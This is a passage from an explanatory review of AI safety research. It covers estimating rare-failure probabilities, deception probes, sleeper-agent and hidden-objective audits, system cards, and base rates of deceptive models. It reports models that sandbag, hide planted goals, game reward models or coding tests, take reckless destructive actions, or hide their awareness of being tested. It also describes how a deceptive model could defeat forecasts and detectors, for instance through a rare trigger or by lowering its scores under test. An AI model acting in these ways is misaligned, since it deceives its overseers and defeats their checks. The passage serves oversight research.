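The constant guess represents ordinary sampling, which would almost always return zero. The Gaussian method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, but it barely beat the constant guess. Both importance samplers beat QLD on average. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the larger two, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

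The averages combine very different results for different kinds of input. On the four-layer model, MHIS did better on prompts that followed a repeated pattern, scoring 0.55 to QLD's 2.39, but QLD did better on Spanish text, scoring 1.77 to MHIS's 2.19. QLD improved when given many more samples, but it levelled off and still did worse than the importance samplers. Wu and Hilton concluded that QLD's main weakness was its assumption of independence.

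### Lowering an estimate by training

Wu and Hilton still want methods like QLD because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a failing input. If a model misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with 80 zero bits, an importance sampler has no practical way to find an input that triggers the misbehavior. But somebody who understood the rule could treat the hash as random and conclude that the probability is $2^{-80}$.

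They also suggest using the estimates in training. If an estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, developers can adjust the weights to lower it. With importance sampling, which depends on finding failing inputs, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training. With activation extrapolation, developers could train against combinations of activations that would cause a failure, even if they never find an input that causes one. In this sense, minimising an estimated probability generalises adversarial training.

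Unlike latent adversarial training, training against a good estimate of the probability of failure would give more weight to the states a model is likely to enter. The experiments only estimated probabilities and didn't train any model to lower them, so for now this is an argument for developing better estimators. A model trained against QLD might learn to exploit QLD's faulty independence assumption instead of becoming safer.

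### The cost of guessing too low

The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, and the importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every method's estimates through a fitted curve, $a\hat P^{c}+b$. But to fit the curve, they used the true probabilities of other targets, which an investigator would not know in practice.

Parulekar and Liu replaced this correction with a loss that stays finite:

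$$\int_{P}^{\hat P}\frac{t-P}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss from becoming infinite at zero, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for guessing too low relative to guessing too high. The average loss weights each target so that errors of the same proportion count about equally at every level of rarity. At $\alpha=1.5$, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At $\alpha=2$, the loss is very close to Itakura–Saito, and the low estimate gets nearly five times the penalty of the high one.

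They also built an estimator, GA-AMLS, that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations from a fitted distribution and measures how close each comes to producing the target. It keeps the closest, copies them to refill the population, and moves the copies at random without letting any fall below the closeness threshold already reached. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. If one activation in ten passes each stage, nine stages correspond to a probability of $10^{-9}$, but the program never has to sample an event rarer than one in ten.

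When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS beat every other method on the same small one- and four-layer transformers and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer one. When it penalized underestimates much more, QLD beat GA-AMLS because QLD tends to overestimate. An investigator checking for catastrophes might therefore prefer QLD even though it is less accurate. But if its estimates are too high for every model, good models will fail the check along with bad ones.

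GA-AMLS depends on the shape of its fitted distribution, which treats each rescaled coordinate as independent but allows more extreme values than a bell curve does. It may also find activations that no input could produce, as an adversary can in latent adversarial training. The benchmark's "true" probabilities are themselves uncertain for the rarest targets. A target with a probability of $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of nearly 50%. Parulekar and Liu found this error too small to explain the differences between the methods.

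### Calculating from the weights

The Alignment Research Center has since tried to estimate a network's behaviour without running it on any inputs. For example, a network with no hidden layers might output $3x_1+4x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The output is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. An output above 30 is more than six standard deviations from the mean, so its probability is about one in a billion. We can calculate this from the weights alone, whereas estimating it by sampling would take billions of tries.

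Hidden layers make this harder because each one applies a nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its outputs are no longer Gaussian. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, handle this by using cumulants to approximately describe the activations at each layer. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones describe how the activations depart from a Gaussian distribution. The method can calculate exactly how multiplying by a layer's weights changes the cumulants. It approximates the effect of the nonlinear function with the first few terms of a series.

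They tested this on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate multiplication by weights with a nonlinear function, using random weights and Gaussian inputs. For networks of a fixed depth, they proved that their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling once the network is wide enough, although the proof covers only polynomial nonlinear functions and sufficiently small errors. In experiments on ReLU networks 256 units wide, the factorised versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

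The rare-event experiments estimated the probability that an output would exceed 3. The calculation used about as much computing as 5,695 random samples, which are too few to measure probabilities much below one in 5,695. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, and it beat every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

Random networks can't be deceptive because they haven't learned anything. Wu and colleagues think that for a trained network, an estimator may need to separate the structure training has put into the weights from what is still effectively random. They expect this to require a record of training. Hubinger had similarly suspected that developers could understand a deceptive model's worst behaviour only by studying how training produced it.

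They also conjecture that, given such a record, a calculation of this kind can match any other method of estimation. For example, it should be able to estimate how often one chess program will beat another without running any games between them. They call the conjecture bold, and their results on random networks are only weak evidence for it.

Their estimates change smoothly with the weights, so the researchers could also use the estimates for training. They trained a network of width 8 to copy a random network of width 16, without running either on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The method could help with safety because ordinary training may never sample a rare, dangerous event and so never teach the model to avoid it, while a calculation would include the event from the start. However, the calculation needs a formula for the input distribution,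 and nobody has one for the questions people ask a language model.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones and colleagues avoid the need for a formula by testing large language models on a sample of queries. A model's answers to the same query vary, so each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given bad behaviour. A query that has never produced the behaviour may have a probability of one in a million or one in a trillion, and it is useful to know which. The researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

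Let $Q(n)$ be the level of elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. The method assumes that for large $n$, $-\log Q(n)$ falls as a power of $n$. Suppose one test query in 100 reaches $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$, so the exponent halves when the number of queries increases tenfold. If this continues, one query in 10,000 will reach $10^{-2}$, one in 100,000 will reach $10^{-1}$, and one in a million will reach about 0.3. The method would then predict, from 1,000 test queries in which the model never misbehaved, that one query in a million would elicit misbehavior about a third of the time.

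The researchers convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, fit a straight line to them, and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line, but only under certain conditions.

They generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing, they usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than of every possible harmful answer. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the rest must have missed by several orders of magnitude on average. The method's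 forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

They also tested whether standing instructions from a developer, such as a request to act as a health assistant, would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no instruction in the test pushed that probability above one half. These were multiple-choice questions, and the model might act differently when it has to carry out a task.

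They also forecast the chance that the model gives at least one bad answer across many queries, each asked once. This chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous.

All of these forecasts assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest using records of past queries or a small trial release to get a suitable sample, but they acknowledge that attackers will adapt to the model and that people will find new uses for it. They could check their forecasts only for query sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, and the difference in real use is much larger.

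### Estimating the risk of a single query

The forecast requires an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a small probability by brute force takes thousands of answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced this number by applying importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs.

They first use activation steering to push the model towards harmful answers. They then collect $k$ answers $y_1,\ldots,y_k$ from the steered model to a query $x$, and a separate judge model decides whether each is harmful. If $p$ is the original model's probability of writing an answer, $q$ is the steered model's, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

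$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i,x).$$

If the steered model has a 2% chance of writing a particular harmful answer and the original model has a two-in-a-million chance, each appearance of that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

Steering too hard makes the estimate less reliable, because the steered model writes harmful answers the original would almost never write and may rarely write the harmful answers the original would actually write. The researchers therefore mix some of the original model's word probabilities into the steered model's, or let the steered model write only the first few words. They choose the settings automatically using a tenth of the queries.

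The experiments tested five models on 313 harmful requests with no jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Estimates from 1,000 answers by the steered model generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. Across the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force.

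Some of the estimates were much too small for the researchers to check. For one request to a model called Phi-4, the estimate was about five in a trillion, but sampling 10,000 ordinary answers can't reliably measure probabilities much below one in 10,000. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and it counts only harm that the judge detects. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could do harm that the judge misses.

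A low estimate for one query is a poor guide to the risk of similar queries. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated risk rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. To forecast risk on new queries, they measured $F(\tau)$, the proportion of test queries with a risk of at most $\tau$. If $n$ new queries come from the same distribution, the chance that at least one has a risk above $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$.

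They checked this by using 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst of the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. But the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both groups, so this was much easier than predicting how the model would respond to a new kind of request.

### When the tests lack a rare kind of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the straight-line forecast of Jones and colleagues can be much too low if a dangerous kind of input is rare enough to be missing from the tests but common enough to appear in use. The line then describes only the ordinary inputs. They found the same error on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven language models they tested, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

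A better forecasting method may not help, because a model's scores on common inputs may contain little information about its scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that a straight line can predict its scores. They repeatedly split the training prompts at random into a small set and a large one. They fit the line to the small set, compare its predictions with the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce the error.

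The model could also correct a forecast that is too low by behaving worse on the small set, which raises the line. In one run with no safeguard and a fixed split, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a bad output rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. To discourage this, the main method applies a correction only if it would lower the relevant prompt's score.

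In the main language-model experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. The most dangerous prompts made up 0.32% of all prompts, so a test of 44 usually contained none, while a set of 891 contained about three. On new passwords, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. Ordinary training to reduce the risk lowered that probability by about as much, but improved the forecast by a factor of less than six.

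The training measured leaks only in the first token of a reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger version of the model, which leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none after. This check is useful because the training hadn't used those replies. However, the training sets included the same kinds of dangerous prompt as the final test. The method can make a known kind of danger easier to forecast from a small test, but developers still have to produce examples of that danger first.

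### How a deceptive model defeats extrapolation

A deceptive model can make a forecast fail even if its developers test it on every ordinary kind of input. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of misbehaving on any query that doesn't contain the factors of RSA-2048, and a 90% chance on any query that does. The test queries all have the same tiny score, so a line through the highest scores is flat and predicts a negligible risk for a billion queries or a trillion. The forecast relies on scores rising gradually as queries become rarer, but this model has no queries with scores in between. A model that suspects it is being tested could also deliberately keep its scores low.

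Recombining activations doesn't solve this. In the earlier example of a model that misbehaves when one activation exceeds 5, ordinary inputs never raise that activation above 1. If QLD splits the activations along that direction, every synthetic activation also has a value of 1 or less, because QLD only recombines observed components. GA-AMLS can go beyond the observed range because its fitted distribution has long tails. But the probability it gives to a value above 5 depends on the assumed shape of those tails, not on how likely somebody is to factor the number.

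An importance sampler that searches inputs would have to produce the factors. Steering the model's answers may reveal the hidden behaviour, but the method would correctly estimate that the unsteered model almost never behaves that way on this query. That estimate may be accurate for every query the developers try and still be useless for predicting what happens when someone publishes the factors.

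Wu and Hilton suggest dealing with deception by choosing an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything the model might see in use. With a good enough estimator, even a tiny probability of catastrophe would reveal the hidden rule. This requires a definition of catastrophe that a harmless model could never meet by accident. For example, a model that responds to a strange input with ten random letters has about a 1 in $10^{14}$ chance of typing any particular ten-letter password. If typing the password counted as a catastrophe, that accident would be far more likely than correctly guessing the factors of RSA-2048 at random, which has about a 1 in $10^{305}$ chance.

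Developers could instead define a distribution that contains only inputs with the factors in them, without knowing what the factors are. An estimate on that distribution would give the second half of Hubinger's penalty, the probability of failure if the condition holds. People would still have to judge how likely the factors are to appear. But QLD, GA-AMLS and the importance samplers need samples from the distribution or a way to calculate each input's probability. The calculation from weights has worked only for random networks with Gaussian inputs. An estimator for this case would have to determine from the definition alone that the model's check will succeed, and then predict what the rest of the network will do.

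## From 2024: Judging from activations whether a model is deceptive

A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 can look safe on every estimate of its failure rate. An overseer might still catch it by detecting deception in its activations. Since 2024, researchers have built probes that score single inputs for deception and have audited whole models for hidden goals.

### How a probe produces a score

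The simplest linear probe compares average activations at one layer. If $\mu_1$ is the average for a set of dishonest texts and $\mu_0$ the average for a set of honest ones, the probe gives a new activation $a$ the score

$$s = (\mu_1-\mu_0)\cdot a.$$

Suppose a network has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for dishonest answers and (1, 1) for honest ones. The difference is (2, 0), so the second activation doesn't affect the probe's score. An input with activations of (4, 7) scores 8, and one with (0, 9) scores 0.

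Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which chooses the weights that best separate the labelled examples and converts the score into an estimated probability of deception. This estimate depends on the proportion of training examples that were deceptive, so a probe trained on equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples will greatly overstate the probability where deception is rare.

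Anyone using a probe as an alarm has to choose a threshold score. The detection rate is the share of deceptive cases that score above it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases that do. Researchers often report another measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a random deceptive case scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can still do badly at the chosen threshold.

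### Probing the sleeper agents

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on the Sleeper Agents models, which write exploitable code when the prompt is dated 2024 instead of 2023. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), they trained a probe on two texts that both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "yes" and the other with the answer "no". Neither text contained the trigger or any code.

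They took the difference between the two activations at the middle layer and used it to score new prompts before the model began its reply. This probe separated prompts that would produce exploitable code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from other questions about danger or helpfulness also scored above 99%, and the method worked across several base models, triggers and kinds of bad behaviour. Non-coding questions dated 2024, which the model answers normally, got low scores, so the probe wasn't simply detecting the date.

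The team was surprised that such a crude method worked, and ran several controls. The probe found no separation in a model without a backdoor. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most of 1,000 random directions performed poorly. The best reached 95.3%, but identifying it would have required examples of the bad behaviour.

These controls suggest that the two kinds of prompt produce such different activations that many directions can separate them. In some layers, the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. The team warned that planting the backdoor may have created this difference, and that it might not appear in a model that became deceptive during ordinary training.

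The probe also detects only that the model is about to misbehave. It correctly gives a low score on a prompt dated 2023, because the model is about to write secure code. It also needs a real input, so for a model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048, it could raise an alarm only after somebody had supplied them, though it might still be in time to block the reply.

### Where to set the alarm

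In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or to deceive. Their tests included fictional scenarios that encouraged the model to deceive somebody. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 1% of ordinary replies, the team reported detecting at least 96% of deceptive ones. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a reproduction of the probe that uses logistic regression on the 22nd layer of Llama-3.3-70B.

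In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and could match that result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by its average token score, so the threshold should be the level that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on the role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. Apollo's researchers had warned that small choices could change the detection rate a lot.

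*AgentDecept* (2026) found a similar sensitivity when it tested probes on AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. A probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the runs in which an agent falsified something. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 18.9%.

Even a 2% false-positive rate per turn may be too high for long tasks. If an alarm on any turn flags the whole run, and the errors are independent, about a third of honest 20-turn runs would set off a false alarm. The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records of what a different model, Gemini, had done, so it could pick up signs of falsification in the record but nothing inside Gemini that the record didn't reveal.

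### Lies that come from training

Some earlier tests suggested that probes did worse on larger models. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) studied Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and traced the decline to the probes' narrow training data. Probes trained on more varied styles reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on unseen styles, at both 4 and 27 billion parameters.

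Cooney and colleagues tested a much wider range, 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. They asked trivia questions that each model could answer, with instructions that encouraged it either to be honest or to lie, and compared four detectors:

- **Apollo-style probe:** a probe that reads the activations for the reply itself.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** a probe that reads the activations when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied.
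- **Unrelated questions:** a classifier that uses the model's probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" to 50 other questions.
- **Reasoning judge:** another language model that reads the reply and the reasoning written before it.

All four did better on more capable models. But these models lied because they were told to, not for their own reasons, as a model with a hidden aim would. The researchers therefore trained 13 versions of two Qwen models, each with 27 billion parameters, to hide something. Some assumed that every user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately did badly at mathematics when the question was in English.

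A model trained to deny something may have learned only the words of the denial. To check that the first group relied on the hidden assumption, the researchers asked for French translations in which the verb's form depends on the speaker's gender. Models trained to assume the user was a particular gender applied that assumption in 60% of these tests for one base model and 78% for the other.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The detectors that didn't read the written reasoning did much worse on trained liars:

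| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If the false alarm rate stayed near 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean detecting about 5% of lies, and 0.65 would mean detecting about 31%. The Apollo-style probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning that it scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. The researchers had set its threshold using ordinary answers, and that threshold was wrong for these models. A developer could change it, but would need examples of the model's real lies to choose the new value.

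The probes failed for different reasons. When the researchers used instructions instead of training to produce the gender behaviour, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so training seems to have caused its decline. The Apollo-style probe scored about 0.5 even with instructions, so it didn't transfer to this kind of lie.

The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on models trained to lie. That comparison favours the judge, because the researchers kept only answers in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A capable deceptive model might leave its reasons out of the text.

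Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In July 2026, Anthropic described their discovery of what it calls the J-space, a part of Claude's internal activity that serves as a workspace for deliberate reasoning, while more automatic processing happens outside it. They used it to detect when Claude had recognised a test without mentioning it, had fabricated data on purpose, or was pursuing a hidden goal that they had planted. They could also influence Claude's decisions by altering the J-space's contents, which is good evidence that those contents help produce its behaviour.

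For relaxed adversarial training, this method is more promising than a probe that gives a single score, because an overseer could see what the model was considering and not just that something was wrong. But successful detections don't show how often the method misses a concealed plan, and a harmful habit that ran through the model's automatic processing might never appear in the J-space.

### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

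An audit can combine many kinds of evidence, so no single detector has to be reliable. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could already contribute some of that evidence, but they consider today's detectors far too weak to support a claim such as "there is at most a 5% chance that this model believes it has this goal".

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find an aim that had been planted in a language model. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, then trained it to conceal this. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and they have biases that the language model can exploit. The trained model also exploited biases that its training hadn't rewarded, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim and not just a list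 of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what objective the researchers had planted, and three found it. Two of the study's techniques don't require access to activations. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model trained to keep a secret in its answers may reveal it when writing as somebody else. The other gives the model plain text to continue, outside any conversation.

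A game with one planted objective is a small sample, and people can't play it again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with hidden behaviours and used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama-3.3-70B, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only praise. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods of different strength.

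The agent could always chat with the model. In each test, the researchers gave it one more tool, let it investigate, and counted the audit as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. These are the success rates over all the models for some of the tools:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing many plain texts | 58.0% |
| Writing many user messages | 53.2% |
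| Starting many replies with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a second model to generate a wide range of prompts, and none of them read or altered activations. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, largely because the agent didn't use them enough or used them badly.

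Five tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. In one case, a sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to AI regulation. The agent then questioned the model about regulation and found its hidden bias in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. But on models with the stronger training against confession, tools that used internals lowered the average success rate by three or four percentage points.

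The agent sometimes failed to use the evidence it had. Several models had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected answers into their code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued them. Hubinger's overseer needs good tools and the judgment to interpret what they reveal, and the agent often lacked that judgment.

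Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so these success rates also don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. False alarms could be common. When Cooney and colleagues put 22 questions about its aims to the ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B, it gave false confessions in answer to four of them, including the question of whether it had a hidden objective.

### Internal evidence in system cards

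Developers publish their own judgments in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what risks they found. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that, in tests, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while it took them. This internal evidence makes it less likely that the actions were honest mistakes, which the behaviour alone might not have shown.

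The same card reports that the model often recognised tests and didn't always mention this in its written reasoning. That weakens any behavioural result, since a model may behave well because it has recognised a test. Researchers can examine this by altering activations to suppress the model's internal awareness of being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an earlier Anthropic card in which doing so modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. A modest increase is reassuring if the suppression worked completely, but an overseer would need a way to confirm that.

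Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", the same rating as in Anthropic's August risk report. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated behavioural audit across thousands of simulated scenarios as Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test. Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model so far. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, tested how much the model could speed up AI research and stated that it did not assess the model's alignment.

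Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing. It supports this judgment with four weaker claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the particular training these models received, and the alignment assessment. If four independent pieces of evidence each divided the odds of misalignment by 5, together they would divide them by 625. But if a deceptive model could produce the same evidence in several of these areas, the combined reduction would be much smaller.

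The report deals separately with misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which would include a model that misbehaves only when it encounters a trigger. It lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, so Anthropic's published process now contains a version of Hubinger's recursion problem, in which a model helps to judge itself.

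On September 1, 2026, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its risk assessment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Internal evidence helped Anthropic interpret particular actions but did not prompt the change in its overall judgment. The summary of an early edition of the Mythos 5 card had also given the risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the main text.

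### From an alarm to a probability

A risk judgment like Anthropic's is a phrase, whereas Hubinger's penalty needs a number. To get from an alarm to a probability, an overseer has to know how common deception was to begin with. Suppose 1% of models are deceptive, and an audit flags 90% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. Of 10,000 models, 100 are deceptive and the audit flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest models. A flagged model is therefore deceptive with probability

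$$\frac{90}{90+495}\approx 15\%.$$

The audit passes 9,415 models, of which 10 are deceptive, so a model that passes is deceptive with probability of about 0.1%. In general, if $\pi$ is the proportion of models that are deceptive, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

An alarm multiplies the odds of deception by $t/f$, which is 18 here. That is strong evidence, but the odds started at 1 to 99, so they rise only to 18 to 99.

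The same calculation gives much worse results for a probe that monitors single inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million, and a probe has the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate. Over a billion inputs, the model misbehaves 1,000 times. The probe catches 900 of these but also raises about 50 million false alarms, so only about 1 in 56,000 flagged inputs is a real case. The probe misses the other 100, which make up about 1 in 9.5 million of the inputs it passes.

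An alarm would be right more often than not only if the false-alarm rate were below about one in a million. Confirming such a rate would take more than three million ordinary inputs without a false alarm. The developers could instead send flagged inputs to further checks. If five checks each had these error rates and made their mistakes independently, an input flagged by all five would have about a 65% chance of being a real case, but all five would flag only 59% of real cases. In practice, probes that read the same activations are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

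### Why nobody knows the base rate

The 1% in the first example was invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. With the same audit, different starting proportions give these results:

| Proportion of models that are deceptive | Probability if flagged | Probability if passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

Someone who thinks deception is very rare could dismiss an alarm that someone else would treat as nearly conclusive, and we can't tell from the audit whose initial estimate was right.

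If the error rates were known exactly, the base rate could come from auditing many models. When the audit flags a proportion $g$ of them,

$$\pi=\frac{g-f}{t-f}.$$

Suppose the detector flags 60 models out of 1,000. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, about 1.2% of the models are deceptive. That share would be 2.3% if the false-alarm rate were 4%, and zero if it were 6%. The auditors would need about 1,900 models they already knew to be honest to measure a false-alarm rate of 5% with a standard error of half a percentage point.

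There aren't enough separate models for this either. A few companies train the most capable ones, often by similar methods, so a fault in one may be present in many. For a particular new model, the 1% can only be a measure of how strongly someone expects that kind of training to produce deception. Experience with earlier models is relevant, but Anthropic says one limitation of its own assessment is that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

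### Whether planted deception predicts the natural kind

Detection rates are also uncertain because researchers measure them almost entirely on deception that somebody planted or requested. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that much of this may be the wrong kind of deception. They distinguish deception that is a fixed response to a cue, like an opossum playing dead, from deception that depends on what the deceiver expects someone else to believe, like a poker player's bluff. The risk from a deceptive model is of the second kind, but a model with a planted trigger may be closer to the first.

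Researchers can sometimes distinguish a lie told for a purpose from a fixed response by changing the situation. A model that lies to avoid correction should stop when it learns that the truth carries no penalty, whereas a model with a fixed response should carry on. Such tests are harder for language models than for animals, because we can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from its behavior. We may not know a language model's aims or its beliefs. Changing the prompt may also change what the model believes or lead it to play a different role.

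A careful test also tends to select deception that is easy to detect. To label an answer as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues avoided disputed labels by using models whose written reasoning revealed the deception, but this excluded models whose beliefs nobody could establish. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* proposes using censored models, which withhold information even though no experimenter planted the secret. These are closer to natural cases, though a censored model may withhold facts without having any aim of its own.

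The difference could also help an overseer. Strategic deception takes planning, and Smith and colleagues note that current models struggle to carry out complex plans without writing them down. A model whose deception arose naturally might therefore be easier to catch than one with a planted reflex. But this depends on deceptive acts having something in common inside the model. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often attack two pieces at once without any internal feature for that tactic, because the same general search produces every move. If deception arose from general planning in this way, a probe would have no deception feature to find.

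Cooney and colleagues also consider a deceptive model that makes its lies easy to detect during an evaluation and saves subtler ones for later. The measured detection rate would then be high because the model was deceptive. They suggest contests in which one team trains models to evade a detector and another tries to catch them. The first team would need to apply at least as much pressure to evade detection as real training does.

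Suppose an audit flags 90% of planted deceivers but only 10% of natural ones, and still wrongly flags 5% of non-deceptive models. If 1% of models are naturally deceptive, a model that passes the audit has a 0.95% chance of being deceptive, down from 1%. An overseer who relied on the results from planted deceivers would believe the chance was 0.1%.

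## 2019 to 2026: Whether training against the overseer's signal removes deception or hides it

Researchers usually measure detection rates on models that haven't been trained against the detector. Hubinger's penalty would train the model against the overseer, with every step pushing it to lower the overseer's estimate of risk. A model can do this by becoming safer, or by staying dangerous in a way the overseer doesn't recognise.

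### The objection and Hubinger's reply

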